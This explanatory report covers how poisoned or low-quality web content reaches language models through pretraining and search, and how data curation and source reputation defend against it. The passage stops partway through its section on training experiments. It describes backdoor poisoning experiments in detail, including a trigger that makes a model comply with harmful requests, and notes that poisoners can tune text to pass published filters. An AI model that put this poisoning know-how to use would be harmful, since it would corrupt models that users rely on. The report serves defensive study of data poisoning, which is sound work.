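# Source reputation and data curation as defences against poisoned or low-quality web content in language models

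## How a web page can reach a model's answer

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are assistants built on such models. Much of their information about the world comes from web pages, which almost anyone can publish. Many of those pages are unintentionally wrong or worthless. Others contain text that someone put there to change models' answers, which researchers call data poisoning.

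Developers have two broad ways to keep such text out of answers. Data curation means choosing, removing and weighting documents before training a model on them. Source reputation is a judgement about the site or author a text comes from, made without checking the text itself. The two overlap, since a developer who removes every page hosted on a list of disreputable domains is curating by reputation. But much curation is based only on the text itself.

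Suppose that in March 2024 someone sets up a website that looks like a local newspaper and publishes an article claiming that a small town has closed its reservoir because of contamination. The reservoir is still open. The article can get into an assistant's answer because a developer trained a model on it, or because the assistant found it while searching the web.

### The training route

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organisation, has described this stage in unusual detail for its open models, and *Olmo 3* (2025) gives the steps and the numbers.

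The process starts with a crawler, a program that follows links and saves copies of the pages it finds. The Olmo team took its general web text from Common Crawl, a public archive that many training sets draw on. They used 104 snapshots, with a cutoff at the end of December 2024, containing 252.6 billion documents in total. If Common Crawl's crawler found the reservoir article at any point that year, the article is probably among those documents.

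Next, the team removed addresses on a blocklist of spam and adult sites, then documents that were too short, too long, full of symbols, highly repetitive or not in English. This filtering cut the collection by 84.6%, to 38.8 billion documents. *FLUX* (2026), a paper on preparing web data, reports that existing methods for cleaning Common Crawl share a largely similar design, and that most rely on general rules of this kind. None of these rules checks whether a claim, such as the reservoir's closure, is true. A fluent English article of ordinary length will usually pass if its domain isn't on a blocklist.

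The next step is deduplication, the removal of repeated text. The web is full of copies, partly because crawlers visit the same site many times and partly because sites republish each other's articles. The Olmo team first removed exact copies, which made up 67% of the pool. They then looked for near-identical documents, such as one article posted on several domains with different headers and footers, and kept the most recent version from each group they found. Finally, they cut long passages that recurred across documents. This left 9.7 billion documents. If someone pastes the reservoir story onto fifty domains, this stage will remove most of the copies. Fifty reworded versions are more likely to remain, because the software compares wording and can't detect that they all make the same claim.

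Deduplication also discards some information about quality. The Olmo team, which removed duplicates, cites earlier work in which a high number of copies was a weak sign of quality, presumably because people tend to copy things they find worth reading. For anyone worried about propaganda, deduplication still seems worthwhile, since it is easy to make many copies of a page.

The team then sorted the surviving documents by topic and scored each one with a quality classifier, a small model that rates documents by their resemblance to text chosen as good. The team used the score to help decide whether to drop a document, include it once or include it several times in the final mixture of about 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

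During training, the model predicts the next token, and the training software compares the prediction with the real text. The software then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the real text slightly more likely. The reservoir article's influence, if it has any, is a slight change in numbers that every other document has also changed, and the model stores no separate record of the article. The model may later repeat the article's claim without linking to the page or indicating that the claim came from one.

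### The search route

Retrieval means fetching web pages or stored documents when a user asks a question and giving them to the model to read. *Web search tool*, Anthropic's developer documentation for Claude, explains that the model decides when to search. It searches for recent events, prices and other things that change, and answers directly when the question concerns established facts. So a page about a reservoir closure has a real chance of reaching an answer through search, whereas a page with a false claim about basic chemistry mostly has to do so through training.

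Before an assistant can find a page, a search engine must crawl it and index it, which means storing it in a form that can be looked up quickly. OpenAI runs one crawler for training (GPTBot) and another for search (OAI-SearchBot), and site owners can allow either without the other. If they allow both, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both training and search.

The search engine then ranks pages. Google tells site owners that its search engine's AI answers rely on its ordinary ranking systems. The model also generates several related queries, which Google calls query fan-out. For example, a question about a lawn full of weeds might lead to searches for herbicides, chemical-free removal and prevention. Someone who asks whether the town's water is safe might therefore trigger a search about the reservoir without mentioning it, and each extra query gives the false article another chance to appear.

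Finally, the model reads the results and writes an answer with citations. In newer versions of Anthropic's tool, the model can first write and run code that filters the results so that only the relevant parts reach it. A citation doesn't mean that anyone has checked the page, but a careful user can click through and see, for example, that a supposed newspaper has no staff or history.

### Blocking a page and removing what a model has learned

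Once someone notices the fake newspaper, developers can stop it from reaching answers through search almost immediately. Those who use Anthropic's search tool can include a list of blocked domains, or a list of the only domains allowed, in each request, so a change takes effect with the next question. Site owners who want to withdraw their own pages wait a little longer, since OpenAI says its search results take about 24 hours to reflect the new setting.

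However, a blocked domain's claims may still appear on other sites. Sadeghi (2025) reported in *AI and Data Voids* that some chatbots stopped citing the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin sites that republish propaganda in very large volume, but still repeated Russian disinformation and cited other propaganda sites for it. Sadeghi is an editor at NewsGuard, which rates news sites and sells AI developers a product for this problem.

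Text that a model has already learned is much harder to deal with. A site owner who blocks Anthropic's training crawler keeps only the site's "future materials" out of training data. For older material there is machine unlearning, which alters a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain documents. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) starts from the premise that such information can be difficult to remove without retraining the model from scratch. In *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025), researchers at Tsinghua University and Ant Group tried six mainstream methods on three models. Much of the supposedly erased knowledge came back when they emphasised the right keywords in the prompt. More drastic methods damaged the model's general abilities. Newer methods may do better. Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026) propose one in *Forget What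 Comes Next*, but they too start from the observation that poisoned examples can remain statistically detectable after unlearning.

Retraining from scratch takes a lot of computing. Developing the base model used over 90% of the computing in the Olmo 3 project. Retraining may also fail to fix the problem. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) points out that if a developer has found only some of the poisoned documents, the rest will stay in the data and the new model will learn the same thing again. These are strong reasons to check what goes into the training data before training.

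### Reputation, quality and truth

Reputation, good writing and accuracy are separate qualities, though people often treat them as one when they talk about "good sources". Suppose a respected regional newspaper believes the fake site and publishes a polished article saying the reservoir is closed. Meanwhile, a resident who walks past the reservoir every morning writes on a blog, in long misspelt paragraphs, that it is open. The newspaper is wrong, but a filter based on either reputation or writing quality would keep its article and drop the blog.

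Something similar happened in November 2017, after a gunman killed worshippers at a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas. Golebiewski and boyd (2018) describe in *Data Voids* how people on Twitter and Reddit tried to tie the killer to "Antifa", the loose left-wing anti-fascist movement. Within hours, Newsweek ran a headline that reported the accusation and attributed it to far-right media. Search results cut off the attribution, so readers saw only "'Antifa' Responsible for Sutherland Springs Murders…". Search engines give news outlets extra weight, so Newsweek's standing helped spread the claim.

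Reputation still has some value. A newspaper with editors, lawyers and subscribers to lose will probably be more accurate than an anonymous site. But that is true of its articles on average, and is fairly weak evidence about any particular one. Some developers of training data do treat factual accuracy and quality of expression separately. *CORTEX* (2026), a paper on organising web text, lists them as distinct things for a data pipeline to assess.

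### Where reputation signals come from

The oldest signal in web search is the link. Brin and Page, in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, the paper that introduced Google, listed "reputation of the source" among the things one can infer about a document without finding them inside it. Their measure, PageRank, treats a link as a vote and counts votes from well-linked pages for more. Each page shares its own score equally among the pages it links to, and the score of page A is

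PR(A) = (1 − d) + d × (PR(T₁)/C(T₁) + … + PR(Tₙ)/C(Tₙ))

where T₁ to Tₙ are the pages that link to A, C is the number of links going out of each of them, and d is usually 0.85.

In a simple example with three sites, the regional paper and the town council link to each other, and the fake newspaper links to the regional paper but receives no links. The formula gives the regional paper about 1.46, the council 1.39 and the fake newspaper 0.15, the lowest score possible. If the regional paper then adds a single link to the fake newspaper, the fake newspaper's score rises to 0.77. The council's score falls to the same figure because the regional paper's contribution is now split between the two sites. Modern search engines use many more signals, but the example shows how much a link from a trusted site can raise a site's score.

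A second signal is human rating. Companies such as NewsGuard employ analysts to judge news outlets on their practices, including whether they correct errors and disclose who owns them. Wikipedia's volunteer editors keep a public list of sources they have debated, with a verdict on how far to trust each. Brin and Page already considered hand-maintained lists subjective, costly, slow to improve and unable to cover obscure topics. Such lists also miss sites that have only just gone up.

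The remaining signal is who can publish on a given page. A newspaper's domain can carry articles that an editor approved, advertisements written to look like articles, and comments from anyone with an account. A single score for the whole domain gives all three the same rating. The comments are user-generated content, as is almost everything on forums and wikis. Who can publish matters in live search because Google confirms that its AI answers can draw on blogs, videos and forum discussions.

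### Data voids and deliberate poisoning

All these signals compare one source with another, so they help most where several sources exist. A data void is a topic with few reliable pages, so a search returns whatever somebody has written. Golebiewski and boyd, who wrote about search engines before chatbots were common, give the example of Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of roughly 500 people. A search for the name brought up mostly automatically generated weather, directory and land-price pages, and they judged that a new site could reach the first page of results fairly easily with a little search optimisation. The invented reservoir is also a data void. Even a ranking system that puts the best source first will put the fake newspaper first if it is the only source on the subject.

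Data voids can open suddenly when a place that few people had looked up is in the news before reliable reports have appeared, as happened with Sutherland Springs. They can also arise without anyone manipulating the results. Golebiewski and boyd mention image searches for "CEO", which returned dozens of pictures of white men because of who held such jobs, how photo agencies labelled their stock and what users clicked on. They think deleting bad pages does little to fix a void unless someone supplies good pages to replace them.

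Bad web content can reach a model by accident or by design. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines misinformation as false or misleading information, regardless of intent. Poisoning requires an adversary, who inserts "a handful of meticulously crafted poisoned samples" into the training data, as the survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) puts it. Wei and colleagues also describe attacks on search, in which an adversary fabricates evidence, slips documents into the collection that a system searches, or tunes a page so that it ranks higher.

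A poisoner can look up the published filtering rules and write text to satisfy them. A filter that removes nearly all ordinary junk, which isn't tailored to get past it, may therefore do very little against one person who has studied it.

### Kinds of evidence

Developers' documents describe what a company does or wants outsiders to know, and for open models they can be very precise. They seldom include measurements of whether a filter made answers more truthful. Training experiments can measure this, because researchers add a known amount of bad text and compare the resulting model with one trained without it. However, the models are often small, and because the researchers choose how much bad text to add, the experiments cannot measure how much poisoned text gets past a real company's filters.

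Audits can show that training data contains certain pages and that a finished model repeats a claim with search switched off. It is harder to link the repeated claim to particular pages, because the same claim usually appears in many places and the model has no record of where it learned it. In laboratory tests of search-connected models, researchers give the model a set of pages and change one thing, such as the publisher's name, while leaving the text alone. This isolates the effect of reputation but does not test whether the false page would have ranked high enough for the model to read it.

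Tests on live assistants cover the whole chain from web page to answer. Some researchers plant a harmless false page and wait to see whether it turns up in answers. Others ask about falsehoods already in circulation. Sadeghi explains that NewsGuard's analysts take claims from a proprietary database and put them to chatbots while posing as, for example, a voter or a worried parent. Because the analysts pick claims that are false and spreading, the failure rate for everyday questions could be far lower than the one they measure. An assistant might also fail a test one month and pass it the next because the company has changed the model, the search index or the list of blocked sites, and outsiders usually cannot find out which.

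## What developers disclose about filtering and weighting sources

Developers of open models publish their filtering steps in enough detail for outsiders to repeat most of them. At each step, the developer judges either a page's source site or its text, usually the text. A site's reputation matters mainly at the start, when a crawler selects which sites to visit, and at the end, when the developer decides how often to use each collection of documents in training.

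### Choosing which sites to crawl

Common Crawl is a small Californian non-profit. For *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, a Mozilla report, Baack (2024) interviewed its director and its main crawl engineer about how they pick pages. In August 2023 their database held about 25 billion known addresses, and each monthly crawl fetched three to five billion pages. To choose among the addresses, Common Crawl scores every domain by harmonic centrality, a measure of how few links separate it from other sites:

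H(A) = 1/d(B₁, A) + 1/d(B₂, A) + … + 1/d(Bₙ, A)

Here B₁ to Bₙ are the other sites, and d(B, A) is the fewest links a reader must follow to get from B to A. A site with no route to A adds nothing.

In the PageRank example, the regional paper and the town council link to each other, and the fake newspaper links to the regional paper. Under harmonic centrality, the regional paper scores 2, the council 1.5 and the fake newspaper 0. If the regional paper then links to the fake newspaper, the fake newspaper's score rises to 1.5, the same as the council's. This time the council's score doesn't fall, because harmonic centrality doesn't divide a site's vote among the pages it links to. Common Crawl's staff chose the measure because they think it handles spam better than the alternatives.

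The score determines whether Common Crawl visits a domain and how many of the domain's pages it collects. This first step therefore assesses the site without using its content. According to a Common Crawl blog post, search marketers have noticed this and now connect a site's centrality with its visibility in AI systems.

However, Common Crawl warns on its statistics page that highly ranked domains tend to be underrepresented in its archive, because its crawler skips pages that site owners have blocked and limits the load it puts on their servers. Baack cites the New York Times and Facebook as large sites that block the crawler from most or all of their pages. If respected newspapers opt out and propaganda sites don't, propaganda will make up a larger share of the archive, whatever the ranking formula.

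It is also doubtful that well-linked sites have better text. Ostendorff (2026), in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, tested this for the Common Crawl Foundation by running ten quality and topic classifiers on about 3 million documents from 532,628 hosts (a host is roughly one website). Differences between hosts accounted for 43% to 62% of the variation in scores, so knowing the host helps predict the score. But centrality, a measure of how well linked a host is, was a poor way to find good sites. In a simulated crawl limited to 10% of the pages, visiting the most central hosts first collected 0.7 to 1.8 times as many high-scoring pages as visiting hosts at random. A crawler that knew each host's true quality would have collected 4 to 8 times as many.

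Ostendorff suggests fetching about three pages from each host, scoring them, and then crawling the best-scoring hosts in depth. At small crawl budgets, this gathered up to 7.8 times as many high-scoring pages per fetch as crawling every host to the same shallow depth. However, the scores measure predicted usefulness for training, which isn't the same as accuracy. Someone could get a fake newspaper crawled in depth by writing it well, without first persuading well-known sites to link to it.

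### Blocklists, text rules and deduplication

A blocklist of web addresses is the most direct way developers judge a site, but it usually removes little. *CuraWeb* (2026) describes a dataset drawn from twelve years of Common Crawl. Removing exact copies reduced it from 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion, and a blocklist of spam and adult sites then removed another 2.3 billion, or 5.5% of the remainder. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a similar filter for "known malicious domains".

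Rules based on a text's length, symbols and repetition also remove good material. *FLUX* describes the main difficulty as a trade-off between the quality of a dataset and how much of it survives. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the usual thresholds removed a lot of high-quality material from the technical pages, so the developers separated these pages from the rest early on and gave each group its own filters. English prose had to reach a minimum quality score, while mathematics went through no quality classifier. Rules written for prose probably misclassify mathematical pages as junk because those pages are full of symbols.

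The JoyAI developers also used a classifier to detect text that their policies prohibit. This comes closer to judging a page's claims, but most content policies wouldn't prohibit a false report about a reservoir.

Deduplication compares texts and generally ignores who published them. The Olmo team, for instance, kept the most recent document in each group of near-copies. If a content farm reposts a newspaper's article a week later, deduplication may keep the content farm's copy and discard the original. The model would learn much the same words either way, but anyone who later filtered out the content farm's pages would also lose the newspaper's article.

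### How OpenAI chose text for GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI's early papers are still the clearest example of a developer giving extra weight to trusted collections. For GPT-2, released in 2019, OpenAI's researchers considered using Common Crawl but found much of it unintelligible. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, by Radford, Wu and colleagues, explains that paying people to check the whole web would have cost far too much, so they collected pages that users of the forum site Reddit had already picked out by linking to them in posts with at least 3 karma (roughly, upvotes minus downvotes). After cleaning, the 45 million links yielded a dataset of slightly over 8 million documents, called WebText.

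The researchers took the votes as a sign that readers had found a link "interesting, educational, or just funny". These criteria don't include accuracy, and anyone with a few Reddit accounts could reach the threshold. But in practice the method favoured established news outlets. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, examined an open copy of WebText and found that 1% of its domains supplied 75% of its documents. The BBC and the Guardian supplied the most, about 1.5% each.

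For GPT-3, OpenAI did use Common Crawl, but filtered it first. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) describe the method in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They trained a classifier to tell WebText, Wikipedia and a collection of books apart from unfiltered Common Crawl. It gave each Common Crawl document a score s between 0 and 1, where 1 meant a close resemblance to the trusted collections. Instead of using a fixed cut-off, the team drew a random number for each document from a Pareto distribution, which mostly produces small values, and kept the document if the number was greater than 1 − s. With their chosen setting of 9, the chance of keeping a document works out as

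P(keep) = 1 / (2 − s)⁹

A document with a score of 1 is always kept. The chance is 42% at a score of 0.9, 2.6% at 0.5, and 0.2% at 0. The team wanted mostly high-scoring documents but also a few that didn't resemble the trusted collections. Rewriting a planted false article so that its score rises from 0.5 to 0.9 makes it about 16 times as likely to be kept, whichever site hosts it.

The site matters at the next step. The researchers decided how much of the training each collection would supply, and deliberately didn't make the shares proportional to size. Their table gives these figures for a model that reads 300 billion tokens in all:

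| Collection | Times read | Share of training | Tokens available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.4 | 3% | 3 billion |
| WebText2 (an expanded WebText) | 2.9 | 22% | 19 billion |
| Books1 | 1.9 | 8% | 12 billion |
| Common Crawl (filtered) | 0.44 | 60% | 410 billion |
| Books2 | 0.43 | 8% | 55 billion |

The Common Crawl figure matches the dataset's share of training, since 60% of 300 billion tokens is 180 billion, or 0.44 of the 410 billion available. More than half of the filtered Common Crawl text was therefore never used. The model was trained on a typical Wikipedia page 3.4 times, 7.7 times as often as on a typical Common Crawl page. Wikipedia's rounded share would give 3.0, but rounding can explain that difference. Rounding can't explain the difference for WebText2, where 22% of 300 billion tokens would mean about 3.5 passes, not 2.9. With either figure, text that Reddit users had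 voted for was used at least six times as often as other filtered web text.

The ratio of 7.7 applies only to web pages that survived the filter. A page with a score of 0.9 had a 42% chance of surviving and, if it did, was read 0.44 times on average. Including the chance of removal, the average was about 0.19 readings, so Wikipedia pages were read about 18 times as often. A mistake or hoax gets the same extra weight if it is on Wikipedia when a developer copies it.

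Common Crawl supplied 60% of the tokens GPT-3 was trained on, but some writers overstate this share. Baack puts it at more than 80%, and Common Crawl's blog repeats this figure, which is Common Crawl's share of the tokens available for training (410 of 499 billion).

Other developers of that period made similar choices. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports that Microsoft and NVIDIA trained their model on 3.2 passes through Wikipedia and 3.6 through a Reddit-based collection. *GLaM* (2021) describes a quality classifier that Google trained on Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. To choose the weights, however, Google considered how well each collection worked in a smaller model, and took care not to repeat small collections such as Wikipedia too often.

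### Quality scores and factual accuracy

Gururangan and colleagues tested whether GPT-3's classifier gave higher scores to accurate reporting, which would have offered some protection against false news even though it wasn't designed to. They rebuilt the classifier from OpenAI's description, and their version distinguished the trusted collections from raw Common Crawl with 91.7% accuracy. They then used it to score about 9,900 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rate as reliable and 7,700 from outlets rated as unreliable.

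In the study, scores for articles from reliable and unreliable outlets did not differ significantly (p = 0.085). Small samples can produce such a result, but these samples were large. By the standard formula for the test used, this p-value means that wherever a developer had set a cut-off, the shares of reliable and unreliable outlets' articles passing it would have differed by at most about two percentage points.

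The fact-checkers rated outlets rather than individual articles, so some of the 7,700 articles were presumably true. But if the classifier had detected anything closely related to accuracy, the gap should have been bigger.

The researchers collected 910,000 articles from American high-school newspapers to find out what did affect the scores. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 percentage points higher than those about food, with other features held constant. Doubling an article's length raised its score by about 9 points, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered it by about 5 points. Newspapers from larger schools in richer, more urban and better educated areas also scored higher, although these factors explained only 14% of the differences between schools.

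Fabricated political news is often long, impersonal and about elections, so a quality filter that favours these traits would score it highly. The same filter would mark down a blog post by a resident who saw on his walk that a reservoir was still open, because he writes in the first person about his own experience.

The classifier wasn't much better at recognising good writing. On 12,100 essays from an English-language exam, its scores had a correlation of 0.12 with the human examiners' marks. The essay question affected the scores far more, and essays about whether advertisements exaggerate scored highest. OpenAI had trained the classifier to recognise text that resembled certain collections, and a false news report can easily resemble a true one.

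### Newer open pipelines

Since then, researchers have changed what their classifiers look for. *DataComp-LM* (DCLM, 2024) set up a competition in which everyone starts from the same pool of Common Crawl text and uses the same training recipe, so any difference in the results comes from the data. The full pool contains 240 trillion tokens. Participants in one track may only filter the pool, while those in the other may also mix in outside sources such as Wikipedia.

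*OPEN-1B* (2026) summarises how developers filter the two best-known collections. DCLM-Baseline's developers apply simple text rules, remove duplicates and then run a quality classifier trained to recognise text that resembles answers to instructions and posts on a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. FineWeb-Edu's developers use similar rules and deduplication, then a classifier that scores how educational each page is. OPEN-1B's developers kept only the FineWeb-Edu pages that scored at least 3, about a quarter of the total.

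An educational tone isn't evidence that a page is correct. A fake encyclopedia article about a reservoir, with dates, capacities and a section on water treatment, might well score higher for educational quality than a true two-line notice from the local council.

Some developers write scoring instructions that mark down commercial junk. For *MoganBert-TR* (2026), a Turkish model, the team had a large model score sample pages and trained a small, fast classifier to imitate its scoring. The instructions gave gambling and adult pages a fixed score of 0 and kept advertisements, property listings and pages written for search engines below 3. This could catch a lot of worthless content, including some of the pages people write to influence AI answers. It would be less useful against political falsehoods written in the style of ordinary news.

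The DCLM team also tested PageRank, which is closer to a measure of source reputation. Ostendorff reports that they sorted documents into five groups by PageRank and found that no group made better training data than a random sample. He suggests this may be because better-linked sites tend to have higher quality scores within a single domain ending, such as .com or .de, but not when all endings are pooled. Another possible reason is that the tests measured general ability, and a model could score equally well on those whether or not it had read well-sourced news. The result leaves open whether link-based reputation would make a model less likely to repeat a planted claim.

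According to Ostendorff, the classifiers in current pipelines use only a page's text. Domain blocklists and collections built from social media links, such as WebText, were the only signals he found in use that draw on a page's place on the web.

NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC relies most heavily on scores. It combines three classifiers and sorts web pages into five quality levels. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the company trained only on the medium, medium-high and high levels. It also had another language model rephrase many of the pages to produce more training text. If the reservoir article reached the high level, the rephrased versions would presumably repeat the closure in new wording, possibly several times. They would also lose the amateurish phrasing that might have shown the article was unreliable.

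The same report describes a filter failure that NVIDIA's team discovered only after training had begun. Everyday conversations and advertisements among its translated pages were getting high scores. Before publishing the dataset, the team ran an extra check on these pages with a language model, which removed about 10.6% of their tokens, but the model already in training used data that had not been through this check.

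Developers compare these collections mainly by training models on them and giving those models general tests. In NVIDIA's comparison, which *Physics of Language Models* (2026) cites, equal-sized models averaged 60.1 across ten tests when trained on Nemotron-CC's high-quality text, 57.0 with DCLM and 53.2 with FineWeb-Edu. These scores give developers good reason to choose Nemotron-CC's high-quality text, but they can't show which collection is safest, because a few hundred planted pages that got through would hardly change the average.

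*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) questions whether filtering improves models' general ability. The study compared models trained on 670 million tokens of unfiltered Common Crawl text with models trained on five filtered versions of it. Models with at least 330 million parameters did better when trained on the unfiltered text, if training lasted long enough. Commercial models train on trillions of tokens, so the result may not carry over to them. If it did, developers would lose their main commercial reason for filtering and would have to justify the cost on other grounds, such as protection from poisoning.

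### How newer developers weight sources

Some developers still favour particular sites. For *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025), NVIDIA divided its data into thirteen categories and gave better-rated ones more weight. The first of three training phases used a wide variety of text, while the second and third relied mostly on collections the company considered high quality, such as Wikipedia. Another category contained data derived from Reddit.

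Developers now base most of the weighting within web text on scores for individual pages. The Olmo team reports in *Olmo 3* that repeating the highest-scoring pages consistently worked better than dropping everything below a cut-off and treating the rest alike. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists one high-quality portion of Nemotron-CC, about 614 billion tokens, which its developers used three times. They gave the corresponding medium-quality portion no weight.

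To have text repeated several times in GPT-3's training, an author had to get it onto Wikipedia or get Reddit users to vote for it. Where developers repeat pages by score, a polished article on an unknown site can be repeated too, and an established outlet has an advantage only to the extent that its writing scores well.

Not every developer weights sources by quality at this stage. OPEN-1B's team weighted each source in proportion to its size, so the model went through all of them at the same rate. The team left judgements of quality to the people who had already filtered the collections.

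### The claim that AI companies used domain authority

In an analysis summarised by Library Learning Space (2024), the lead AI attorney and the chief technology officer of the publisher Ziff Davis argued that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic rely heavily on premium publishers and understate this reliance. They also argued that the companies selected text by site reputation, using "domain authority", a score that reflects how well a site ranks in Google searches.

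The published pipelines described here don't support the second claim as a description of what developers did. OpenAI selected WebText's pages by Reddit votes and GPT-3's web pages by their wording. Reddit users often link to the BBC and the New York Times, so a collection built from their links would contain many high-authority domains even if nobody used an authority score. The companies may have used such a score for models whose data they haven't described, but a high share of famous outlets isn't enough to show that they did.

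Ziff Davis, which owns CNET, PCMag and IGN, also has a commercial interest in the answer, because publishers can ask for more money if AI companies depend on their work. The first claim is more plausible, at least for collections like WebText, where a few well-known domains supply a large share of the documents.

### What closed laboratories disclose

Developers of the most widely used assistants disclose far less that can be checked. Baack reviewed 47 text models published between 2019 and October 2023. At least 30 used filtered Common Crawl, but he could not classify some of the others because their developers had released too little information. OpenAI and Meta gave no account of the training data for GPT-4 and Llama 2.

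OpenAI and Anthropic now publish a document called a system card with each major model. It usually names broad types of data, such as public web pages and licensed material, and mentions filtering. Readers can't tell from this whether the company excluded a particular propaganda network or how many times it trained the model on Wikipedia.

The EU's AI Act requires somewhat more disclosure. Companies that provide general-purpose models must publish a summary of the content they trained on. In the European Commission's template, larger companies list the top 10% of the domains they scraped, measured by the amount of content. This should eventually show whether a company collected a lot of text from a large state broadcaster. A fake local newspaper with forty articles would almost certainly be too small to appear. The list also wouldn't show which pages survived filtering or how many times the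 model was trained on them.

Outsiders sometimes learn about developers' sources through business deals instead. Klonick and DiResta (2026), in *Invisible Source Skew*, describe how Google won an auction in August 2026 with a $10 million bid for the internal records of the bankrupt Spirit Airlines, including roughly 100 million emails. Google said the data would help improve its products and AI models. The sale was not yet final, and Google had promised to remove personal information first. They also cite reports that OpenAI and Google each agreed to pay Reddit about $60 million to $70 million to license its data. A licence shows that a company wants a source, but not how much weight the company gives it in training or in search.

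### Source controls in live search

When an assistant searches the web, search ranking and lists of allowed or blocked domains affect which sites it reads. An ordinary user can know that these controls exist without knowing which sites a company favours or excludes in its own assistant.

Companies can also tell the model how to treat what it reads. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a published document about how the model should behave, says Claude should be sceptical of content from unreliable websites. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, says models should treat instructions found inside web pages as information, not as commands. The OpenAI rule addresses pages that try to take control of an assistant, for example with a hidden line telling it to recommend a product. It does not address false claims, such as a fake newspaper's report that a reservoir has closed. Anthropic's guidance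 does apply to that report, but the model first has to recognise the site as unreliable, which the site's owner has worked hard to prevent.

A site can also look current long after updates have stopped. Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's software, seems not to have updated any article since 24 April 2026, according to Klonick and DiResta. In August, more than 13,000 suggested corrections were waiting for review. By one outside estimate, AI systems had cited it about 356,000 times, most often in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. If a developer had added it to a list of approved domains in March, it would probably still be on the list.

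Companies can change which sources an assistant uses without telling anyone, and the clearest examples involve Reddit. Klonick and DiResta report that Reddit's share of the citations in ChatGPT's answers fell from roughly 10% to around 2% in September 2025. One popular explanation was that Google had stopped letting automated tools fetch 100 search results at once at about that time. Firms that collect Google results could then see only the first 10 or 20, and many Reddit pages rank lower. The marketing software company Semrush thought this change was probably too small to explain the whole drop, and suggested that OpenAI might also have deliberately reduced its use of Reddit.

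Reddit's share of ChatGPT's search citations fell again in August 2026. Promptwatch, which sells data on how often AI systems cite companies' websites, found that the share held steady at 3.83% from 18 July to 7 August. It began falling on 8 August, the day ChatGPT changed how it splits a question into several searches, and averaged 0.52% from 14 to 17 August, a drop of 86%. OpenAI had not explained either drop.

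Both explanations for the 2025 drop are plausible. If OpenAI cut back on Reddit because anyone can post there, it was judging the source's reputation. If Google's change caused most of the fall, one of the largest sources of user-generated content nearly disappeared from ChatGPT's citations for reasons unrelated to its reliability, and it could return just as suddenly. ChatGPT would have been much more likely to cite a false claim planted on Reddit in July 2026 than one planted in late August.

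## Training experiments: how much bad text it takes, and whether source labels help

A false page that passes a developer's filters doesn't necessarily change what the model says. In training experiments, a few hundred poisoned documents can teach a model to respond strangely to a phrase that appears nowhere else, but changing its answer to an ordinary question seems to take far more.

### The 250-document experiment

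*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers planted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a chosen trigger. The trigger was the word SUDO in angle brackets, and the behaviour was answering with gibberish.

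Each poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 of these documents into the training data of models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using training compute efficiently, which came to 260 billion tokens for the largest model. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

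To measure the damage, they compared the perplexity of what the models wrote with and without the trigger. Perplexity is a measure of how unpredictable a text is:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n)

Here p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities that a model gives to each token. If every token has a probability of one in a hundred, the perplexity is 100. In this experiment, a rise of 50 was enough to make the text noticeably worse. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size by the end of training, but the attack didn't work with 100 documents.

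The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. Training on more data did not make the larger models safer in this experiment. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must supply a fixed percentage of the data. If so, reaching 0.0035% would take about 5,400 documents for the 13-billion-parameter model and about 123,000 for a corpus the size of the Olmo team's 5.9-trillion-token mixture. A larger corpus also draws on more sites where an attacker can publish. Souly and colleagues conclude that such attacks get easier as models grow.

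A near-constant count also makes it harder for filtering to stop an attack. If an attacker publishes 10,000 documents and a filter removes 95% of them, the remaining 500 are twice as many as this attack needed. The filter would have to remove 99% to leave 100.

The researchers found the same pattern in other settings. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and planted a trigger that made it switch from English to German. They varied the share of poisoned text from 0.1% to 5%, but the attack's success still depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had been trained on. Later they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a model already trained as an assistant, so that a trigger would make it comply with harmful requests. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

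Commercial models are much larger than any of these. In its account of the study, Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. It also points out that an attacker's main difficulty is getting pages into the training data, rather than the number of pages needed. An attacker who could guarantee that one page would be included could make that page longer.

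### Why a false belief should be harder to plant

Each poisoned document trained the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. The clean documents probably never contained the trigger, so they didn't teach the model to continue normally after it. This would explain why extra clean text made so little difference.

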